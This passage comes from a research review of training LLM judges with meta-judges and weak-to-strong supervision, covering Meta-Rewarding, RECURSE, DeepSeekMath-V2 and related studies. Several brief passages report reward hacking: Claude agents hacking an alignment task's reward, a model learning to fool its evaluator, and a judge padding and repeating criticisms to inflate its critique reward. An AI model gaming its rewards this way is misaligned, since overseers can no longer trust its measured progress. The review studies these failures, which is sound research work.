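- **The judge's verdicts vary.** Suppose instead that a judge with 60 percent accuracy is always right on 60 cases in a hundred and always wrong on the other 40. Its two judgments then never disagree, the meta-judge has nothing to decide, and the judge learns nothing. Wu and colleagues avoid wasting comparisons on such cases by choosing the answer whose scores vary most, but this doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Rad and colleagues find the same limit for their method, which can't make a model more likely to use a correct approach that it never tries.
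- **Judgments are either right or wrong.** A real judgment can reach the right score for a bad reason.
- **Retraining copies the winners exactly and affects each kind of case separately.** In practice, what a judge learns from plain answers may help or hurt it on polished ones. DPO can also push a judge beyond the proportion of right verdicts in its training data, which makes it move faster in whichever direction the labels point.
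- **Data are unlimited.** With few comparisons, random errors don't cancel completely, and the judge may learn some of them.
- **The meta-judge's accuracy stays the same on each kind of case.** A frozen meta-judge may well become less accurate as the judge changes.

The model also simplifies by drawing a sharp line between plain and polished answers. In a real system, answers don't come labeled this way, and it isn't obvious which cases a judge will treat as alike. Experiments with weak teachers and strong students are informative here because the teachers are models that make recurring mistakes.

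### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a weak model could train a stronger one. They had in mind a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on the correct answers to see how well the first copy could have done.

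The measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 80, the student has recovered half the gap. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, from almost nothing with the weakest teachers to more than 40 percent when teacher and student were closer in size. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, although the teachers' labels never improved.

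Burns and colleagues got their least encouraging results from reward modeling, the task most like judging. The students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20, which gives little reason to expect large gains in a judge. Those students were also far stronger than their teachers and already had much of the knowledge they needed, whereas in Meta-Rewarding the same model is both judge and meta-judge.

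When the student was much stronger than the teacher, a reward model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. This resembles the judge with the large blind spot, which first learns what the meta-judge gets right and later what it gets wrong. Burns and colleagues estimated that stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap for reward models and 15 for language tasks, but they could identify the peak only by using the correct answers.

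They also point out that with unlimited data, a student trained only to match the labels should imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. More data always helps in Angluin and Laird's setting because the errors there are random and average out. But a model's systematic mistakes depend on the input, so a capable student with enough data can learn to predict them along with the correct labels.

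As one remedy, Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the recovered share from about 25 to nearly 80 percent for the weakest teacher and the strongest student. Because the method lets the student favor its own answers over the labels, it would be risky for a judge that is confidently wrong about stale bread.

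### When a student outdoes its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) begins with the same difference between random and predictable errors. A teacher model that gives each input a fixed label is either right or wrong about it, so an error probability for a single case makes little sense. Whether a student can correct the teacher's mistakes depends on how they are distributed among similar cases. If a wrongly labelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student tends to treat neighbours alike, copying the mistake would force the student to contradict many correct labels, so it fits the labels better by correcting the mistake.

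Apart from random mistakes, a meta-judge's 70 percent accuracy on plain answers describes a group of cases that the judge treats alike. Severe verdicts on many similar answers can correct a lenient verdict on a polished one, but if the meta-judge was lenient about all of them, its verdicts only reinforce the mistake.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" occurred more often. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of the text. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11 percent of the time and the student only 4 percent, even in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33 percent of the time and the student 35 percent, again in the worst run. The student did not improve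 on the teacher's labels for positive reviews, even though those labels were well above chance.

That result is a reason not to conclude too much from the invented model. Correct labels on most positive reviews weren't enough, because wrongly labelled reviews also need correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues measured this connection by paraphrasing reviews and found it much weaker for the positive ones, as their theory predicts. They tested only one simple task in detail, but their account explains both the success and the failure.

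Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how large the improvement is. They call the remaining difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's labels the misfit. For numerical predictions, with squared error, they proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

If the teacher's scores have a mean squared error of 1.0 and the student ends up at a mean squared distance of 0.3 from them, the student's error is at most 0.7. Training finds the function closest to the teacher within the set of functions the student can produce. If that set is convex, meaning it contains every blend of its members, and the truth lies inside it, the bound follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result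 to classification, which is closer to choosing between two judgments.

The theorem guarantees improvement only from misfit, which is what the student fails to copy from its teacher, so a student that can copy its teacher exactly is guaranteed none. But disagreement alone doesn't show progress, because the proof assumes that the student can represent the truth, or come close to it. A judge that has never learned why bread goes stale, for example, may disagree with its meta-judge out of ignorance.

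These explanations apply to a student that is stronger than its teacher. The case of equals matters more for Meta-Rewarding, where the judge and meta-judge share all their weights. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student with exactly the teacher's capacity and learning method. In linear regression, a limited number of examples prevents such a student from fully reproducing the teacher, so a shortage of data can have the same effect as greater ability. The judge in Meta-Rewarding might benefit in a similar way, but linear regression is a very different setting.

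Other recent theory explicitly separates random from systematic error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds, again for linear regression, that a student can filter out the random variation in its teacher's labels but is limited by whatever the teacher is structurally unable to represent. The student may even discard information it could have learned to match the teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, in a simple kind of neural network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so when the teacher's error falls to a tenth, the student's can fall to about a hundredth. It also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

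The practical advice is to stop training early and to select which labels to train on. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends limiting the student's training so that it doesn't overfit the weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal representations to estimate which labels to trust. If the meta-judge with the large blind spot abstained on polished answers, the judge would stay at 60 percent on them and reach 100 percent on the rest, or 82 percent overall instead of 55. But someone has to recognise the blind spot first, and gains on familiar data may not help with that. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines this problem in reward models whose students face preferences unlike those they trained on.

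In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week on ways to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on labels from one with half a billion, and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap on a chat dataset. A group of Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 97 percent. Better methods got far more out of the same weak teacher on that dataset, but the agents found those methods by testing them on an evaluation server, which needs correct answers to measure the recovered gap. Anthropic also reports that the agents hacked the reward in ways it had not anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results vanished in production.

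## The Meta-Rewarding experiment: one model in all three roles

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested Meta-Rewarding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is now a small and dated model. The experiment still matters for the regress objection because they reported that both the actor and the judge improved even though they didn't train the model as a meta-judge. The evidence is clear for the actor but weaker for the judge. The meta-judge also changed so much during the experiment that we can't tell what a constant one would have achieved.

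### Two runs from the same starting point

The Meta-Rewarding run lasted four rounds and used judgment pairs only in rounds 1 and 2. Wu and colleagues took its prompts from a pool of 20,000 written by a larger Llama model. For the baseline, they trained the same starting model for four rounds on answer pairs alone, which amounts to Self-Rewarding.

The two runs differed in more than the judgment pairs. Both used the same method of length control, but with different settings. The parameter ρ, which sets how far the procedure may favour short answers over high scores, was 0 in the baseline's first three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth. In the Meta-Rewarding run it was 0, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.4. Wu and colleagues also stopped training at different points. In round 2, for example, they kept the baseline model after one pass through the data and the Meta-Rewarding model after four.

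The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult questions. A GPT-4 model graded both.

| | AlpacaEval 2, baseline | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, baseline | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
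| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Meta-Rewarding gained 14 points on AlpacaEval 2, and the baseline gained 10 without a meta-judge. The headline gain, from 22.9 to 39.4 percent, is larger because it starts from the original Llama model and so includes about 2.5 points from the human-ranked judging examples. Wu and colleagues got 24.57 percent for the original model in their own evaluation, which would make the full gain about 15 points instead of 16.5.

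"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" gives no margin of error for its AlpacaEval results. If each of the 805 prompts counted as a plain win or loss, each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone. A lead of 0.6 or 0.9 points would then be little evidence of a real difference, while a lead of 4 points would be suggestive. The paper also reports no repeat runs, so we can't tell how much the results depend on chance in training.

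On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding's final lead over the baseline was only 1.8 points, and the 95 percent intervals extend about two points either way, so they overlap widely. The baseline was slightly ahead in round 3. On MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks two-turn conversations out of ten, the Meta-Rewarding model led in every round and ended at 8.29, against 8.03 for the baseline and 8.12 for the original Llama model.

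The timing of the lead on AlpacaEval doesn't fit well with better judging as its cause. In round 1, the same model wrote and scored the answers for both runs, so better scoring can't explain the 0.9-point lead. Round 2 was the first in which a judge trained on judgment pairs scored the answers. By round 3, the judge had completed both rounds of judge training, but the lead shrank to 0.6 points. It then rose to 4 points in round 4.

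The different length control in round 4 probably explains little of that jump. When Wu and colleagues repeated the baseline's last round with ρ at 0.3, its win rate rose only to 35.83 percent. Better judging may have helped the actor after a delay, but a single pair of runs isn't enough to rule out chance.

Wu and colleagues also let a larger, separate reward model, Starling-RM-34B, choose the answer pairs in round 1. The actor's win rate fell slightly, to 24.63 percent, and they suspect that Starling's preference for long answers was the cause. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports reruns of Self-Rewarding in which a small separate judge, AutoJ-6B, did about as well as the model judging itself, and the larger AutoJ-13B did clearly better. A separate judge can evidently help or hurt, depending on which one is used, but neither experiment replaced a meta-judge.

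### What happened to the judge

Two tests measured the judge's agreement with GPT-4, one on pairs that each version of the judge picked itself and one on 170 fixed pairs. A third used rank correlation to compare the judge's scores with human rankings of 580 answers to 190 prompts. The correlation is 1 if the judge and the people put the answers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

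In the table, B is the baseline and M is Meta-Rewarding. The percentages give agreement with GPT-4 after removing ties.

| | Own pairs, B | Own pairs, M | Fixed pairs, B | Fixed pairs, M | Human rankings, B | Human rankings, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds | 73.51% | 73.51% | 51.79% | 51.79% | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Round 1 | 59.59% | 68.75% | 57.97% | 57.23% | 0.298 | 0.210 |
| Round 2 | 60.00% | 72.34% | 53.43% | 56.58% | 0.347 | 0.382 |
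| Round 3 | 72.68% | 76.80% | 55.90% | 61.24% | 0.251 | 0.329 |
| Round 4 | 78.42% | 79.33% | 53.12% | 59.54% | 0.283 | 0.326 |

On its own pairs, the Meta-Rewarding judge scored below its starting level after both rounds of judge training. It passed that level only in rounds 3 and 4, which had no judgment pairs. Wu and colleagues emphasise its 12-point lead over the baseline in round 2, but the baseline had dropped by more than 13 points by then and later recovered without judge training. By round 4 the lead was less than one point. Judge training may have softened a temporary drop, but this test shows little sign of a lasting benefit.

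The baseline's recovery may mean that practice in answering also improves judging, as Yuan and colleagues had expected. It may also reflect the test, because each version of the judge is tested on pairs it picked itself, and a version that happens to pick answers further apart in quality gets an easier test. The percentages also leave out ties. Counting each tie as half an agreement lowers the final figure from 79.33 to 64.50 percent, which implies that about half of the pairs were ties.

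The fixed pairs are a fairer comparison because every version judges the same ones, and they are the best evidence that the meta-judge helped. The Meta-Rewarding judge ended about 6 points above the baseline and 8 above its own starting level. But the original Llama model scored 56.49 percent before its training on human-ranked examples, so the gain over that model is only 3 points. Because there are so few pairs, each final figure also has a standard error of about 4 points.

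Only the human rankings don't depend on GPT-4. The judge's correlation with them fell sharply in round 1, peaked in round 2 and ended at 0.326, almost exactly where it began. From round 2 onward it was higher than the baseline's, which ended at 0.283. The published paper mentions a notable increase in agreement with people but omits two caveats from the preprint. The preprint said that this improvement was "not sustained over later training iterations", probably because the answers the model trained on had come to differ from those that people had ranked. It also said that the judge improved little on answers it had not written itself.

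Silva and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that Meta-Rewarding agreed significantly more than Self-Rewarding with both GPT-4 and people, though it improved more slowly in later rounds. This overstates the result for human rankings, where the judge lost nearly all of its gains.

### The meta-judge changed after a single round

Because the meta-judge shared its weights with the judge, training the judge changed the meta-judge too. In round 1, when two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score 63.04 percent of the time. In round 2, after one round of training, it did so 97.68 percent of the time, so always picking the higher score, regardless of the reasons given, would have matched nearly all its choices.

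Preferring the higher score is sometimes right. Perhaps most of the low scores were unfair, and the judgments themselves had also changed between the two rounds. But suppose the lower score was the right one in a fifth of the pairs. The meta-judge chose the lower score in only 2.32 percent of all pairs, so it was right in at most 12 percent of that fifth. Such a consistent error eventually makes a judge worse, even if the meta-judge is right most of the time.

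The answer that blames dry air for stale bread received both 5s and 2s. A meta-judge that almost always prefers the higher score would rank the judgments that gave it a 5 above those that gave it a 2, and training would then reward the judge for missing the error.

The judge did become more generous, with its average score rising from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. This left little room to tell good answers from excellent ones. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75, although its instructions asked for whole points. Wu and colleagues initially saw some benefit in these finer scores, but they list the crowding near the top of the scale as a limitation. Ties on the fixed pairs are consistent with this crowding. The agreement figures with and without ties imply that the final Meta-Rewarding judge scored both answers equally in about 22 percent of the pairs, compared with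 about 5 percent for the baseline judge.

A feedback loop may explain the drift. The meta-judge's mild preference for high scores in round 1 would have trained the judge to give higher scores. Because the same weights then served as the meta-judge, this tendency could carry over to its choices in round 2. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The meta-judge's position bias grew as well, from an average of 43.92 to 68.11 percent. For judgments with equal scores, it rose from 47.79 to 87.75 percent. Wu and colleagues don't define these percentages. If they give the share of pairs in which the winner changes with the order, then in round 2 fewer than a third of the pairs had the same winner in both orders. Comparing each pair in both orders keeps such a bias from favouring one judgment, but it can't identify the better judgment when the meta-judge's choice depends on the order. Wu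 and colleagues report that position bias persisted despite their corrections and hindered further gains in round 3, which is presumably why they stopped training the judge after two rounds.

### The run that Wu and colleagues left out

This experiment tests a circular setup in which a single changing model produced the answers, judged them and chose between the judgments. People still contributed from outside, by ranking the examples that first taught the model to judge and by writing the marking scheme. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many self-training methods for evaluators keep human input of this kind, so their place between human and automatic supervision depends on what still anchors the evaluator.

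The results count somewhat against the regress objection. The actor finished ahead of the baseline and the judge did better on the fixed pairs, even though no meta-meta-judge took part and the meta-judge became more biased. But the results don't show that a judge can learn from a constant meta-judge, because Wu and colleagues never froze the meta-judge or compared its choices with ground truth. GPT-4 graded every test of the actor and two of the three tests of the judge, so part of the measured progress may be closer agreement with GPT-4's preferences.

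The drift doesn't prove that freezing would have been better either. A frozen meta-judge would have kept its milder preference for high scores, but also its initial position bias. It would also have had to compare judgments from a changing judge.

A decisive experiment would need at least four runs from the same starting model:

- One trains on answer pairs alone, like the baseline.
- Another adds judgment pairs from a meta-judge that changes with the judge, as in Meta-Rewarding.
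- A third takes its judgment pairs from a frozen copy of the starting model.
- The last uses judgment pairs in which a coin toss decides the winner.

The coin toss matters because training on judgments might help or harm the model regardless of the labels. All four runs would need the same prompts, ρ and stopping rule, and each would have to be repeated several times. Judge training would also have to last longer than two rounds, since a harmful meta-judge can look good at first.

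In every round, people would mark the better judgment in each of a sample of pairs. Comparing their choices with the meta-judge's would give its accuracy, measured separately for pairs where the judgment with the higher score is better and pairs where the one with the lower score is. People would also have to grade the judge's verdicts and the final answers, so that the results don't depend on GPT-4's preferences.

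If the run with the frozen meta-judge matched or beat the one with the changing meta-judge, then the judge would not need an improving meta-judge in this setting. If the judge stalled while the frozen meta-judge's measured accuracy held steady, the regress objection would gain real support. If the meta-judge's accuracy fell despite the freezing, the run would provide little evidence about what a judge can learn from a meta-judge that stays equally accurate. Keeping a frozen copy of an 8-billion-parameter model would add little to the cost of the experiment, most of which would come from the human labels and the repeated runs.

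### Closer tests in 2026

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and a different training method. Its judge, based on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, checks an answer against a list of rules and gives a reasoned yes or no for each. A checker then reads the judge's reasoning and scores it from 0 to 4. The checker acts as a meta-judge, except that it scores judgments one at a time. For each case the judge writes eight judgments, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The rewards don't use any ground truth.

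In the main run, the checker receives the judge's new weights after every training step. Liu and colleagues also tried a frozen copy of the starting model and a frozen 27-billion-parameter model as the checker. The first test in the table uses 100 prompts with human-verified labels, similar to the training prompts. RubricBench tests picking the better of two answers, HealthBench covers medical answers, and CheckEval measures correlation with human ratings of summaries. Where the table gives two figures, the first is from the checkpoint Liu and colleagues picked as the peak and the second is from the end of training.

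| Checker | Similar prompts | RubricBench | HealthBench | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (judge before training) | 60.8% | 76.0% | 82.5% | 0.422 |
| Updated with the judge | 73.7% / 75.9% | 79.1% / 77.8% | 85.9% / 82.9% | 0.441 / 0.345 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 62.7% / 61.3% | 76.5% / 77.8% | 85.0% / 76.0% | 0.442 / 0.454 |
| Frozen 27B model | 73.1% / 72.4% | 79.9% / 79.4% | 79.8% / 79.7% | 0.471 / 0.459 |

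On prompts like those used in training, the judge gained only 2 points from the frozen copy, compared with 13 from the checker that changed with the judge. This is evidence that a meta-judge sometimes does need to improve. But the judge also gained 12 points from the frozen 27B model, so a checker that starts out good enough can apparently improve a judge a great deal without changing.

The other tests complicate both findings. With the frozen 27B checker, the judge got worse on HealthBench but had the best peak results on RubricBench and CheckEval. With the updated checker, it ended training well below its starting level on CheckEval, where the frozen copy did better. Liu and colleagues call it indispensable for the judge and checker to evolve together, but their results support this only on some tests.

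Liu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the checker itself, which Wu and colleagues had not done. On the human-verified prompts, the updated checker gave exactly the right score in 21.5 percent of cases at first, 48.2 percent after 130 steps and 36.0 percent after 200. Sharing weights thus improved the checker and then made it worse. The judge's accuracy on the same prompts rose throughout, so it did not reveal the checker's decline. Liu and colleagues found a good stopping point only by comparing the checker's scores with the human-verified labels.

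An earlier version of Liu and colleagues' checker answered yes or no for each rule, just like the judge. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but the judge's accuracy stayed at 0.73. The share of yes verdicts grew from 73 to 79 percent. They explain that the judge and checker had the same weights, so training the judge to write "yes" more often made the checker write it more often too. Switching the checker to a single score from 0 to 4 largely fixed this, and accuracy rose from 0.724 to 0.787 over the same steps. The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding picked between judgments and gave no verdicts of its own, so the mechanism can't have been identical, but the meta-judge's growing preference for high scores looks like a related failure.

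Liu and colleagues mistakenly list Meta-Rewarding as a method with an external frozen judge. The error is confusing because the 2024 experiment lacked a frozen meta-judge. Liu and colleagues' own study only partly fills that gap, since it changes the model, the task and the training method at once.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a smaller effect of updating. Updating the meta reward model during training, rather than leaving it fixed, raised the results from 0.5493 to 0.5552 with a Qwen model and from 0.6273 to 0.6356 with a Llama model, less than one percentage point each. When the meta reward model learned too fast, the Qwen result fell to 0.5407, worse than with no updates.

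Despite its title, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses a judge rather than a meta-judge, because its evaluator assesses answers. Letting the model evaluate itself as it changed did not noticeably worsen the results. With prolonged training, however, the model learned to fool the evaluator. Early stopping or a small amount of ground truth brought this under control.

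## Meta-judges kept apart from the judge they grade

In Meta-Rewarding, training the judge also changed the meta-judge, because the two shared weights. A separate meta-judge changes only if its developers retrain it. They can also show it information the judge doesn't see, such as an expert's verdict on the same answer. Several systems use only one separate meta-judge, and most of those that train a judge use human labels instead of the meta-meta-judge that the regress objection would require.

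### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A meta-judge can be useful even when people have already marked the better of two answers and a simple program can reward a judge for picking it, because with only two options a judge can easily be right for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with critiques written by people. When the judges picked the right answer, their critiques were still flawed 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44 percent for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. In one example, a judge picks the better of two answers about the French Revolution, but it praises that answer's structure and misses the historical errors in the other.

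Developers can sometimes ask a judge for reasons that a fixed rule can check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a judge of images, replaces written explanations with rectangles drawn on the image. A fixed rule can't check most critiques, so another evaluator has to read them.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier

The best-known system of this kind judges mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, call their judge a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. To train it, they collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of these. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

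R<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward doesn't depend on the list of faults. Suppose a proof divides by a number that might be zero, and the expert scores the proof 0. A verifier that also scores it 0, but objects to a sound step instead, earns the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore added a meta-verifier. Experts graded the first verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and reinforcement learning taught a second model to reproduce their grades. This model reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

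R<sub>V</sub> = R<sub>format</sub> × R<sub>score</sub> × R<sub>meta</sub>,

where R<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the analysis has the required form and 0 if not, and R<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's grade. The objection to the sound step now earns nothing, provided the meta-verifier recognises that the step is sound.

Because the three factors multiply and none exceeds 1, the meta-verifier can lower the verifier's reward but can't raise it. If the verifier gives the flawed proof a 1, R<sub>score</sub> is 0, and the reward stays 0 even if the meta-verifier approves the analysis. A wrong approval leaves the verifier with the reward it would have had without a meta-verifier, but a wrong rejection takes away credit for sound reasoning, which could train the verifier to reason badly if the rejections follow a pattern. Meta-Rewarding had no such limit, since the meta-judge alone decided which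 judgment won.

On proofs held out for validation, the meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier's grades were also part of the training reward, so the verifier may have learned to get higher grades without writing better analyses. Expert grades of the analyses before and after training would be much better evidence of whether they improved.

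### From separate meta-verifier to shared model

The separation in DeepSeekMath-V2 didn't last, because Shao and colleagues also trained the verifier on the experts' grades of analyses so that it could do both jobs. The verifier then replaced the meta-verifier in training the actor, which had to write a proof and then evaluate it. The proof's score counted for 76 percent of the actor's reward and the quality of the self-evaluation for 24 percent. An actor whose proof scored zero could still receive 0.24 if it correctly explained the proof's faults, but it received nothing if it called the proof perfect.

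As the actor improved, its errors became harder to spot, and labelling new proofs took the experts longer. Shao and colleagues automated the work as follows:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the model checks that analysis several times in the meta-verifier's role, and a majority of these checks decides whether it is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
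4. If no analysis finds a valid fault, the proof receives a 1. In the remaining cases, Shao and colleagues discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The meta-verifier's verdicts now helped to produce the scores for new proofs, so expert scores no longer limited the effect of its mistakes on those proofs.

The procedure is also much better at removing false alarms than at catching missed faults. It checks only the faults that are reported, so if every analysis misses one, the proof counts as correct. If each analysis has a 20 percent chance of noticing a particular error, and the misses are independent, 16 analyses will all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. But more analyses won't help if the verifier never recognises that kind of error. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed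 well with expert judgment, though they don't give a rate of agreement.

Experts who graded the finished system's best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These results don't depend on the verifier's assessment of itself. But Shao and colleagues don't report a full run without the meta-verifier, so it is unclear how much the meta-verifier contributed.

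### Showing the meta-judge an expert's verdict

DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier had to determine on its own whether a reported fault was real. An expert's analysis of the same proof to compare against would have made this easier. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested how much such a reference helps, using 49 critiques that its authors had marked as correct or incorrect. In the first condition, a model assessed each critique directly. In the second, it extracted the main points of the critique and of a human critique of the same answers, and a score measured their overlap.

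| Model | Correct without the human critique | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

GPT-4o mini with the human critique did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro without it. The sample is small, but gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to train a verifier of university-level proofs. Their meta-verifier is gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model that they neither trained nor updated. It compares the verifier's output with an expert's annotation, which contains a verdict on the proof's validity, a full analysis and the location of the first fatal error. It then gives one of four grades, depending on how well the verifier's verdict, the errors it found and its reasons match the annotation. These grades agreed with expert assessments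 96.7 percent of the time.

Without the expert's annotation, the same model was a poor verifier. It accepted 95 percent of valid proofs but rejected only 39 percent of invalid ones. A model given an expert's annotation can therefore be a good meta-judge for proofs it couldn't judge well on its own.

Kong and colleagues trained their verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs checked by strong models instead of experts. Their final pipeline scored 82.1 on held-out proofs (the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and invalid ones), clearly beating GPT-5.5. But the pipeline also runs the verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs do, so the score doesn't show what the meta-verifier's grades added. The training proofs addressed the same 245 problems as the benchmark, so the verifier may do less well on new problems.

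Most of the training examples still needed an expert annotation. *Counsel* (2026) is a public dataset of human assessments of judges' critiques in two areas of agent work. It is intended partly for training meta-judges to grade new critiques, which might get more use out of such labels.

### A frozen meta-judge that trains a judge

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a meta reward model whose weights are separate from the judge's. It takes the user's prompt, two answers and the judge's critique as input, and predicts the reward the critique would receive if a human critique were available for comparison. In the main run, about 36,000 of the 164,000 training comparisons came with a human critique. The rest had only a label showing which answer was better.

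As in DeepSeekMath-V2, this known verdict limits the meta-judge's influence on the reward. A judge that picks the right answer gets 1 point plus a bonus for a good critique, while one that picks the wrong answer gets nothing, whatever score the meta reward model gives its critique.

The frozen meta reward model learned from the untrained judge's critiques and was not updated afterwards. The updated one kept learning from the human critiques as the judge changed. Another variant dropped the known verdicts for comparisons without human critiques and used only the updated meta reward model to set the reward there. The table gives each judge's average score on seven benchmarks.

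| Meta reward model | Qwen judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| None, known verdicts only | 0.5347 | 0.6168 |
| Frozen | 0.5493 | 0.6273 |
| Updated | 0.5552 | 0.6356 |
| Updated, without the known verdicts | 0.5579 | 0.6143 |

The frozen model raised the scores by 1.5 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama, about 70 and 55 percent of the updated model's gains. The differences are small, but they come from a direct comparison of no meta-judge, a frozen one and an updated one, which the Meta-Rewarding experiment lacked. They suggest that a judge can learn from a meta-judge that never improves, and that it learns somewhat more from one that is updated along with it.

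Without the known verdicts, the Qwen judge did slightly better, but the Llama judge did worse than with no meta-judge. Most of the Llama judge's loss came from one benchmark, RewardBench 2, where it scored 0.36, compared with 0.51 for the judge trained without a meta-judge. So the known verdicts don't always help, but they seem to protect against a bad outcome that is hard to predict from another model's results.

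The judge also learned to exploit the reward for critiques. When the reward counted how many of the human critic's points the judge had covered, the judge learned to list as many criticisms as possible. After the researchers changed the measure, long training runs led the judge to repeat the same criticism, so they added an instruction to check for repetition. People had to notice the problem and fix the evaluation, even though the meta reward model was being updated throughout.

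The actor benefited too. Four other language models compared answers on Arena-Hard from a small model trained with the finished 7-billion-parameter judge and from one whose judge had learned only from known verdicts. The first model won 52 percent of the comparisons and lost 39 percent. This result reflects the full method, including the human critiques and the updates, so it doesn't show how much a frozen meta-judge would have helped the actor.

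### Rewriting the marking scheme

A meta-judge can also change how a judge works without changing the judge's weights. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Policy Optimization, in which a meta reward model rewrites the judge's marking scheme while the actor is learning. In the paper's essay-writing experiment, the meta reward model rewrote the scheme after every ten batches of training data, 40 times in all.

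At each revision, the meta reward model receives the task description, the current marking scheme, a sample of prompts with the actor's answers and the judge's scores, and any reference solutions. It first looks for inaccurate scores and for loopholes that the actor may be exploiting. It writes new criteria, adds examples and adjusts the scales, then merges its suggestions into one scheme. If several fluent answers that wrongly attributed stale bread to dry air had received high marks, it might add a criterion that the stated cause must be correct, though the judge would still need to know the cause to apply it.

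The judge and the meta reward model are both ready-made Qwen models with fixed weights, and the meta reward model's instructions are also fixed. The only parts that change are the marking scheme and the actor, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the winners of 10,000 head-to-head contests between the resulting essays. The actor did best when both the judge and the meta reward model had 72 billion parameters, and it beat actors trained with fixed marking schemes, including one written by a human expert. The judge's size mattered more than the meta reward model's. Since a 72-billion-parameter meta reward model could help a judge of the same size, its advantage probably came from seeing many scored answers side by side rather than from greater ability.

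The rise in the actor's reward during training is weaker evidence, because each revision tended to add criteria and extend the scales, making more points available for the same essays. The contests avoid this problem, but they measure the essays and not the judge's accuracy. An actor can improve under a more demanding scheme even if the judge applies it with the same errors as before.

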